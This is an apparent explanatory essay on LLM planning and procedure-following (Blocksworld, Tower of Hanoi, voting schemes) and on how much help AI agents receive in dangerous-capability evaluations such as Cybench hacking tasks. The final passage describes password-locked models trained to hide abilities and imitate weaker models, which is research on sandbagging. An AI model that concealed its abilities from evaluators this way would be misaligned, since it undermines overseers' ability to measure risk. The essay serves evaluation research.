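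The researchers tested the last-letter task with up to 20 words, compared with four in the original study, and accuracy fell as the number of words grew. They then changed the rule slightly, asking in one version for the last vowel of each word, and in another for the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second word, and so on. The model did worse on both.

In one of the paper's sample answers, GPT-4 Turbo gave the last vowels of "Analy Daniel" as "ya" instead of "ae", although the prompt excluded y as a vowel. In the other version, where the answer for the same name should be "aa", the model found both letters but kept going back and forth between the two words until it had "aaaiye". It had copied the form of the steps in the examples but didn't stop where they did.

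These two answers fit the researchers' view that the model was imitating the examples, but two is a small sample. The instruction for the second version also includes the phrase "and so forth", which could have prompted the model to continue. Letter tasks are an awkward way to test whether a model can learn a procedure, because the model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

For the third task, the researchers wrote arithmetic expressions such as 2 / (4 − (9 − (6))), with up to 29 operations. The examples showed how to solve the innermost brackets, put the result back into the expression, and repeat. Every intermediate result was a whole number from 1 to 9, so large numbers couldn't cause mistakes.

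That leaves only 118 possible steps (36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions), because the digits and results all range from 1 to 9. The model got all 118 right when it did them one at a time, but still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues argued that it therefore hadn't learned the procedure, because a solver that knows every step and how to combine them can solve an expression of any length.

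The argument is stronger here than for Blocksworld, since these examples do rewrite the whole remaining expression after each step. But the model also has to copy an expression of up to 30 numbers correctly, repeatedly, and the 118 single steps don't test copying. Codex had also added pairs of digits perfectly and made most of its mistakes elsewhere. A program could do the copying and give the model a correct expression after each step, to test whether copying errors explain the failures. If the model then solved the long expressions, its problem would have been keeping track of them. If it still chose the wrong brackets, it probably hadn't learned the procedure.

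### Planning without the procedure

By late 2025, the best models no longer needed a prompt explaining how to solve Blocksworld problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on eight kinds of planning problem from an international competition, and they have since added newer models. They generated 45 new tasks of each kind. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 moves.

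The models had one attempt at each task and couldn't use tools. The prompt contained the rules, the task, and two solved examples from other kinds of planning problem, with no explanation of how to find the plans. It also had a checklist that covered the answer's format and reminded the model that every move must be legal, but it gave no procedure for Blocksworld.

| System | Blocksworld tasks solved, out of 45 |
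| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 28 |

LAMA is a standard planning program, and Corrêa and colleagues gave it 30 minutes for each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks across all eight kinds of problem, compared with 204 for LAMA and 234 for the best planning program in the study.

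For Blocksworld, LAMA's score is a less demanding target than it may seem. LAMA is a general program that searches for a plan using the rules of each puzzle, and it isn't given the fact that taking everything apart always works. A solver that uses this strategy doesn't have to search. In their written reasoning, the Gemini models often used the strategy, which Stechly and colleagues had put in their universal prompt. The Gemini models came up with it themselves and carried it out on far larger problems.

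The models may have remembered the strategy rather than worked it out. Blocksworld is one of the best-known puzzles in planning research, and the strategy appears in the literature. Using new tasks keeps a model from recalling a particular plan, but it could still recall the strategy.

### Changing the names

Researchers often replace the names in a puzzle to reduce the effect of memory. Mystery Blocksworld uses unrelated words for the blocks and actions but keeps the underlying problem the same. Stechly and colleagues gave models these problems with a key for translating the words back. A simple find-and-replace would have recovered the original puzzle, but the key improved performance only a little. The models still did worse than with the usual names, which the researchers took as further evidence that the models couldn't apply advice.

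Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string and provided no key. This makes no difference to a planning program, but most of the models solved fewer tasks. Across all eight kinds of problem, GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, Gemini 3 Pro from 233 to 203, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231.

Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with the random names (39) than with the familiar ones (35), contrary to the pattern in the totals. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be chance. But GPT-5 dropped from 21 to 12 on the same tasks and DeepSeek-R1 from 19 to 3, so these models depended much more on the familiar words.

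Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognized Blocksworld and three of the other puzzles from their structure, as its written reasoning shows, so it could draw on whatever it had learned about them in training. The four puzzles it never identified are therefore better evidence of a general ability. It solved 141 of the tasks from these four puzzles with the normal names and 134 with the random ones. It could still have benefited from similar problems in its training without naming them, but it didn't need familiar words or an explicit identification to solve those 134.

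Not every recent model does this well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tested newer models on Mystery Blocksworld. With no added help, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of the problems and GPT-5.4 only 33.3%. Another language model graded the answers, which is less reliable than using a program to check each move. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score varied by six percentage points, far too little to explain the difference between the two models.

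### What the newer models say about GPT-4

Gemini 3 Pro's success shows that earlier failures didn't reveal a permanent limit of language models. Stechly and colleagues had mostly confined their conclusion to the models of the time, but others had used similar results to argue that language models can't plan.

Gemini 3 Pro is a different model with different training, so its success doesn't show that GPT-4 had the same ability in 2024 and needed only a better prompt. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of prompt as Gemini 3 Pro and solved three Blocksworld tasks, which is some evidence that the older models lacked the ability. A better prompt might have raised GPT-4.1's score, as the stacking prompt raised GPT-4's, but the stacking prompt supplied the procedure.

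Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved so much because OpenAI trained it specifically for problems that require reasoning. If they are right, the ability came from further training, and the right instructions would not have produced it in the older models. Scores from later models also can't show whether GPT-4 learned the procedures it received in 2024 but made slips, or imitated the examples.

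## The full procedure in the prompt: Tower of Hanoi

The prompts for Blocksworld helped GPT-4 a good deal, even though its accuracy fell on taller stacks. But in June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi when given a complete procedure for solving it. Some readers concluded that the models couldn't reason. Others thought the models knew how to solve the puzzle and failed for a different reason.

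### The puzzle and its solution

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, A, B and C, and n disks of different sizes. The disks start in a stack on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to peg C, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

The best-known procedure is recursive, meaning that it uses itself on a smaller version of the problem:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks from A to B by this same procedure.
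2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from B to C by this same procedure.

The minimum number of moves for n disks is M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. The largest disk can't move until all the others are on the spare peg, and the others then have to move again, so M(1) = 1 and M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

A second procedure produces the same moves without recursion. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle (A, B, C for an even number of disks and A, C, B for an odd number). On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The solver needs to know only where the disks are and whether the number of moves so far is odd or even, while the recursive procedure also requires it to remember which of up to n nested copies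 of the procedure are unfinished.

### Apple's test

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, and DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart. They used four puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld, and collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and a single illegal one made the whole answer wrong.

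Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to about zero. They could handle only slightly larger puzzles than the ordinary models. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, then shorter ones near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room to write more.

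Shojaee and colleagues then added the recursive procedure to the prompt in pseudocode, an informal notation for programs. They expected this to help, since finding a solution should take far more computation than carrying one out. But the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble following and checking steps, as well as finding a strategy, and more broadly that they lacked generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argued that reasoning models still can't reason reliably on problems unlike those in their training.

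The conclusion about following steps is well supported, but the broader one is weaker, partly because the models had probably learned the procedure already. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that solutions to their puzzles are well established and likely to be in the training data. If so, the pseudocode gave the models little new information, and it's unsurprising that it made no difference.

They answered this objection by repeating the test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. A row has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right, and an empty cell between them. The two colors must swap places, with each checker sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other color, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pseudocode made no real difference here either.

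The pseudocode for Checker Jumping, however, described a search in which the model tries each legal move and goes back whenever it gets stuck. A computer that follows these instructions will always find the answer, so they count as a procedure, but they don't specify which move to make. The model still had to find the solution by trial and error, which can take far more steps than writing it down. So the test with the unfamiliar puzzle didn't isolate the ability to carry out a known solution.

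### Running out of room, or declining to start

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a short comment by Alex Lawsen and Anthropic's model Claude Opus. They argued that the longer solutions exceeded the models' output token limit. In a later version, written alone, Lawsen (2025) says only that the solutions risked exceeding it. The Decoder reports that Lawsen intended the comment as a joke and that it contains many mistakes, but others had taken up the argument by then.

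It's easy to check. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, estimate that a model needs about 12 tokens to write one move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 255 | 3,060 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,276 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 49,140 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 98,292 |

The solution for 13 disks doesn't fit into the 64,000-token limit, so failures at that size aren't evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all sizes above 12. Even the solution for 12 may not fit, because their prompt told the models to write the complete list of moves twice, once while thinking and once in the answer. But the models' performance collapsed at eight disks, where two lists take less than a tenth of the limit.

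The position of the errors also counts against this reply. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 moves with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) separately tested Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No model's answer was cut off, and the paper concludes that the limit wasn't the main problem.

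A better version of the objection is that the models could have written out the moves but didn't try. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued that when a puzzle needs hundreds or thousands of moves, a reasoning model recognizes this and refuses to start, so nobody knows whether it could have finished. Kevin Bryan, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, argued that training teaches reasoning models to offer an approximate answer, as a person probably would if they had five minutes for a problem that needs an hour.

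This would explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, and it would make the failure one of performance rather than competence. But outright refusals can't account for much of Apple's result, because Shojaee and colleagues analyzed only answers that included a list of moves in the required format. A model could still have listed moves without working out each one.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept each answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks up, so the length of a single answer wasn't the only problem.

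However, an attempt succeeded only if Gemini made every move in every request correctly. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 8% of the time, and could easily fail all ten attempts. The replication therefore shows that long answers don't fully explain the failures, but it doesn't show that Gemini had no workable method.

In another version, two copies of Gemini took turns, and they had trouble with as few as four disks. That puzzle takes only 15 moves, so occasional slips can't explain much of the trouble. In most of the failed attempts, the two copies made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. The problem here does seem to be planning, or at least keeping to a plan the other copy had started.

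Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also confirmed a mistake that Lawsen had noticed in another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. Apple had included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve. With a boat that holds four, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger cases but pointed out that their models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

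### Asking for a program

Opus and Lawsen also asked models to write a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They reported very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens. Writing out the solution's 32,767 moves would take about 393,000 tokens.

A correct program is good evidence that the model knows the procedure, because the program spells it out. It's weaker evidence that the model could have found the procedure, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. It doesn't show whether the model can make the moves itself, because a computer runs the program. On the letter puzzles, GPT-4 with code also wrote a program and left a computer to carry out the steps.

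Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on programs by comparing it to a math exam. A teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. The comparison works only partly, because a student who wrote a correct program for solving integrals would show considerable understanding, even if she made arithmetic mistakes on a long integral. But the ban makes sense for testing how reliably a model can work through a long series of steps, and tools do affect that reliability. Srivastava and colleagues found that without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy on 44 kinds of problem fell by 16.81%, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano's fell by 43.95%.

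### How small errors add up

The calculation for stacks of blocks applies here. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it solves a puzzle with n disks with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
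| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is 77% with eight disks, 60% with nine and 36% with ten. A graph of these results looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed.

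Apple's results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this surprisingly well. R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which implies that it got about 99.3% of moves right. At that rate, it should solve the nine-disk puzzle only about 3% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues reported that its performance collapsed at nine disks.

They considered a related explanation, that choosing each token at random occasionally produces a wrong move. When they made R1 always choose its most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, which shows that random choice wasn't the main cause. But a model can also make mistakes without random choice, so the result doesn't rule out accumulating errors in general.

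A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. If the first error with eight disks typically comes around move 50, the model gets about 98% of moves right. At that rate, it should solve five disks only about half the time, but Claude was nearly perfect with five. Claude also sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Its error rate must therefore have depended on the size of the puzzle, and perhaps on what it had already written.

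### Supplying the plan and measuring the rest

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models in Apple's study knew the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. This is suggestive, but the solution for more than six disks always begins with 63 moves that take the six smallest disks to another peg. A model that remembered the six-disk solution could get that far without knowing how to continue.

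Their own experiment avoids the problem because it requires no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The words determined each step, and the list contained all the information the model needed.

Nearly all the models they tested in the first experiment got the first step right almost every time. Without written reasoning, however, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge. Sinha and colleagues explain why a small improvement matters so much with a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

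H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps, and with 99.99%, to about 6,931.

They also found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, at various rates. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the 100th turn wrong. Even with a perfect history, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length also reduced accuracy. Very large models mostly overcame the effect of length but not that of earlier errors. A model that predicts how a text will continue may be continuing the pattern of mistakes, much as GPT-3 continued the pattern of the examples in its prompt.

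Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't have this problem, possibly because the test removed their reasoning from earlier turns. So it's unclear whether the problem explains Apple's results, in which reasoning models wrote the whole solution in one response.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The result was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 completed no more than six when it had to answer immediately. The models differed this much on a task that only required looking up numbers and adding them, which shows that a model can fail a long task for reasons unrelated to finding a method. However, mistakes in adding numbers are easier to recover from than mistakes in moving disks, because the order of additions doesn't matter and no step can be illegal.

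### A million moves without a mistake

If a model's errors are rare and unrelated to each other, software can correct them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, relied on this to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and called it separately for each of the 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contained the non-recursive procedure, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the software copied into the next prompt.

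The software requested several answers for every move and accepted one once it had three more votes than any other. It also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a vote with a required lead of k picks the right answer with probability:

V = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model gets 99.9% of single moves right, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues observed, its chance of completing a million moves without voting is practically zero. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The system solved the puzzle without an error, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

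Stechly and colleagues had found that a model could get every single step of an arithmetic problem right and still fail on long expressions. GPT-4.1 mini also made single moves almost perfectly, and its accuracy on them didn't fall much as the number of disks grew. When software kept track of its place and corrected its mistakes, the model could continue more or less indefinitely. This is strong evidence that a long Tower of Hanoi is hard because the model has to keep track of its place and avoid mistakes.

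The million moves aren't evidence that GPT-4.1 mini could have planned the solution, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure, divided the task into single moves and designed the voting. They acknowledge this, and distinguish execution from "insight", the ability to come up with a strategy. They also report that language models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one, so models can probably produce the procedure for this puzzle.

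### Mistakes that voting can't fix

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checker Jumping as well as Tower of Hanoi. Their Checker Jumping prompt was much more useful than Apple's because it included instructions for listing the legal moves, recognizing the ones that lead to a dead end, and choosing one of the others, so the model didn't need to search. They tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, all with reasoning.

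In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time, and voting could correct these errors. In Checker Jumping, it made nearly all moves correctly but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of being right to 35%, and a lead of ten reduces it to 12%.

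In most of these mistakes, the model chose the right move but then wrote the new row with one checker too few or too many, usually in a long run of the same color. o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers or the cells might help, but they didn't test it. Anthropic gave Claude almost the same remedy for counting letters.

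When several answers for a move disagreed, the software instead had the model write out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before. The software kept only the sequences that matched the moves already made, then took a vote. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers on each side (195 moves), while voting on single moves failed beyond 11. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with up to 16 on each side (288 moves).

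Looking ahead helped partly because a move could be hard from one starting point and easy from another. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

### Testing the two abilities separately

Apple's test and the million-move test both give the model the procedure, so neither measures its ability to find one. A model could fail Apple's test by making a slip while following the procedure, even if it could have found the procedure itself. The million-move result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could have found the procedure without being told.

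A fairer test would independently vary whether the prompt contains the procedure and how many moves the model has to make. Suppose a model finds the procedure with probability F when the prompt omits it, and makes each move correctly 99% of the time. Its chance of making m correct moves is then 0.99ᵐ with the procedure and F × 0.99ᵐ without it.

| Condition | 10 moves | 1,023 moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
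| Procedure given | 90% | 0.003% |
| Procedure not given, model always finds it | 90% | 0.003% |
| Procedure not given, model finds it one time in ten | 9% | 0.0003% |

A model that always finds the procedure and one that rarely does both fail the long run practically every time, but a tester can easily tell them apart on the short run. The tester would measure execution by comparing short and long runs with the procedure in the prompt, and would measure whether the model can find the procedure by comparing short runs with and without the procedure in the prompt.

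Apple's experiment comes close to this design, because it included small and large puzzles with and without the pseudocode. The models did well on small puzzles without help and failed on large ones either way, as one would expect if execution was the problem. But solving a small puzzle is different from doing a short run on a large one, because a model can solve a three-disk puzzle by trial and error or from memory, without a method that works for ten disks.

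One prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the size of the puzzle from the number of moves the model has to make. It describes a puzzle with ten disks, gives a rule for working out each move from its number written in binary, and asks for only the first 30 moves. It also labels the disks arbitrarily, so that "7" might be the second smallest. Without the rule, the prompt could be a good test of whether a model can find a method, but the first 30 moves are the same as for five disks, apart from the names of the pegs. Starting from a random point in the middle of the solution would avoid this problem. The puzzle would also need to be new, because a model could solve a familiar one by remembering the procedure.

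The collapse at eight disks is no longer a general limit for newer models. GPT-5's 2,176 additions in one turn imply an error rate of roughly one in 10,000 steps. If it made moves as reliably as it added numbers, it would solve ten disks about 90% of the time and twelve about two-thirds of the time. The success of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on large Blocksworld tasks is further evidence of this. To have an even chance of completing a 1,000-move plan, a model needs to make fewer than about one uncorrected mistake in 1,400 moves. However, GPT-5.2, the newest model that Pushkin and Abbé tested, still miscounted rows of identical checkers when run at a low reasoning setting with the whole strategy in its prompt.

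## Measuring how much help an agent received

A tester can easily choose whether to include the procedure for Tower of Hanoi in a prompt. A long practical job, such as breaking into a computer, has no standard procedure, and a person can help with any part of it. Companies and governments test AI agents on such jobs, partly to find out whether the agents could be dangerous. An agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. When an agent succeeds only with help, evaluators have to decide how much that success should count.

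### Hacking with and without guidance

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In each task, the agent looks for weaknesses in a computer system and uses them to obtain a secret string called a flag. The fastest human team on each task took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours to solve it.

The researchers ran every task two ways. In the unguided runs, the agent received a description and some files, and had 15 turns to find the flag. In the guided runs, it answered a series of questions ending with "What is the flag?", with up to five turns for each. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

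| Model | Flags found, unguided | Flags found, guided | Average share of questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Guidance helped surprisingly little, raising the total number of flags found from 31 to 35 out of 320. Four of the eight models found more flags with it and three found fewer. Each model had only one attempt per task, so a difference of one or two flags could be chance. The guided agents also had only five turns for the final question, which left them less time to find the flag if the earlier questions hadn't brought them close to it.

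The questions revealed information. In one task, GPT-4o failed to say which file contained a weakness in the login system. The next question named the file by asking about the faulty operator "used in google2fa.php". GPT-4o answered that question and the remaining ones correctly, so it scored four out of five and got the flag. This score can't show whether it would have found the file by itself.

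On the hardest task, however, no model succeeded even when the questions pointed to the right kind of attack, because the models couldn't carry it out.

These results are now out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that the company had set up, succeeding in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about leading models. According to The Decoder, a newer version of Claude Mythos has since become the first model to complete every cyberattack simulation run by the British government's AI Security Institute.

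Newer tests often build the help into the task. CyberGym gives an agent a general description of a known weakness and asks it to find that weakness in real software. Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time. Another test, from Anthropic, starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in the Firefox browser. When Anthropic removed the crashes caused by the two most exploitable bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. It had apparently recognized those bugs as promising and spent its effort on them, but couldn't exploit them. Useful information can therefore lower a model's score if the model can't act on it.

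### From milestones to bits

Cybench recorded whether guidance led to a flag, but not how much guidance the agent needed. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues tried to measure the help and convert it into a probability that the agent would succeed alone. If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who runs it a hundred times will almost certainly see only failures.

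DeepMind's first remedy was to divide a task into milestones. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it reaches the next. They then multiply the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × P(M₃ given M₂) × …

If an agent starts each of four milestones from a prepared starting point and succeeds one time in ten on each, multiplying the rates gives an estimated success rate of one in 10,000 for the whole task. A rate of one in ten is easy to measure. But the prepared starting points are also a form of help, because they may contain a person's tidy work, while an agent working alone would have to continue from whatever it had produced.

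On the "Implement paper" task, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task was probably below 1 in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a limit applies to a single complete attempt. An agent in use may try many times and may keep its progress when it fails.

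Suppose the agent's true success rate is 8.8% at every milestone, about the highest equal rate that the method allows after forty failures. With ten tries in total, each at a single milestone, the agent would finish the task about 0.8% of the time if it kept its progress, but at most about 0.04% of the time if every failure sent it back to the beginning. The same forty failures are therefore much less reassuring if the agent can save its progress.

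When an agent couldn't reach a milestone, DeepMind used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposed N possible actions, and the evaluators sorted them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert then chose the first one that seemed to make progress. The method measures the expert's contribution in bits.

If a model would take the right step one time in eight, an expert who chooses that step for it supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers that each halve the options. In general, choosing a step that the model would take with probability p supplies log₂(1/p) bits. The bits for successive steps add up, so choosing five one-in-eight steps supplies 15 bits. The model would take all five by itself with probability 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000.

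Evaluators don't usually know p, so DeepMind estimated the bits as log₂(i(i + 1)), where i is the chosen action's position in the sorted list.

| Position in the list | Bits charged | Implied chance of taking the step alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1 in 12 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 1 in 72 |

The implied probabilities for all possible positions add up to 1, as they should. But they depend only on the position, so the formula assigns 1 bit to a first choice even if the model was certain to take that step.

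### Why the estimates were too low

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could solve at least occasionally. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish to compare the estimates with actual success rates.

When only runs that passed every milestone in the prescribed order counted as successes, the actual success rate fell within the milestone method's margin of error for nine of the ten tasks. When every run with a correct final answer counted, it did so for only three. On a problem about quantities of freon, the method estimated a success rate of 56%, but the agent got the right answer 91% of the time.

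Multiplying the rates assumes that every successful run passes through the same milestones in the same order. Someone fixing a large program can often repair the faults in several orders, and an agent may find a route that the evaluators didn't think of, but the method leaves out successes reached in these other ways.

Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, usually by a wide margin. In the simplest task, GPT-3.5 had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting the result, for eight submissions in all. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%. Counting 1 bit of help for each submission would give about the same estimate, since 2⁻⁸ is 1 in 256.

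Højmark and colleagues conclude that no general method can convert these bits to a success rate. An evaluator could extend an easy task by asking the agent to print "hello world" at the end. The extra step would add 1 bit and halve the estimate, although it would hardly affect the agent's chances of success. With enough such steps, the easy task would have as many bits as a very hard one.

The objection applies more to DeepMind's formula for assigning bits than to the idea of counting them. Under the ideal formula, log₂(1/p), a step that the model is certain to take adds no bits. But measuring p for a rare step takes many samples, which evaluators wanted to avoid. The ideal formula would also underestimate the model's chance of success if several different steps could lead to success and p covered only the one that the expert chose.

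Underestimates are especially worrying in tests for dangerous abilities. A developer might release a model because its calculated chance of completing an attack is tiny, even though the calculation left out most of the ways the model could succeed.

### Which failures an evaluator may repair

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written guidelines on when evaluators should help a model. The goal is to measure what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work on its prompts, tools and training, since users or people who steal the model could do that work later. The guidelines sort failures by how easy they are to fix and whether the fix would also work on other tasks.

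| Kind of failure | Example | In the final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to repair on nearly any task | The agent refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Repair it and run the task again, or count it as a success |
| No obvious repair | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Count it as a failure |
| Easy to repair here, but the repair may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it, or try a general repair beforehand and count any remaining failures |

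The evaluators improve the agent using one set of tasks and measure it on another. If the agent does much better on the first set, they may have fitted the prompt to those tasks.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should supply information that applies across tasks, such as the current date or how the agent's tools work, because one passage added to every prompt would solve the problem. If the agent fails because it lacks a hint useful only for a particular task, the failure counts as a real limitation. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

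A safety evaluator may still want to allow more help, because people who misuse a model can write hints too, and some will know a great deal about the task. If an agent fails even with an expert's hints, that is fairly good evidence that someone with less knowledge couldn't make it succeed. Someone who claims that an agent has a general ability needs strict limits on help, because a success with hints may reflect the expert's ability. ARC-AGI-3, for example, has rules about which harnesses count. A guided success at hacking can alarm a safety evaluator and still be poor evidence that the agent could have found the attack unaided.

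More recent work adds other ways to avoid missing an ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising an agent's computation limit changes the measured difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An evaluator can allow more computation without supplying any part of the solution. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between prompting a version of the model trained to help with anything and training the model further on the dangerous task. Training on the task gives much more help, but makes it harder to tell whether the model already had the ability.

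Researchers can test elicitation methods by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used such models in *The Elicitation Game* to compare elicitation techniques. They note that people have sometimes found abilities in ordinary models long after release. Because researchers know that a password-locked model has the ability, they know a method has failed if it doesn't reveal it. With an ordinary model, they can't tell whether the method missed an ability or the model never had it.

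### Eliciting an ability with very little training

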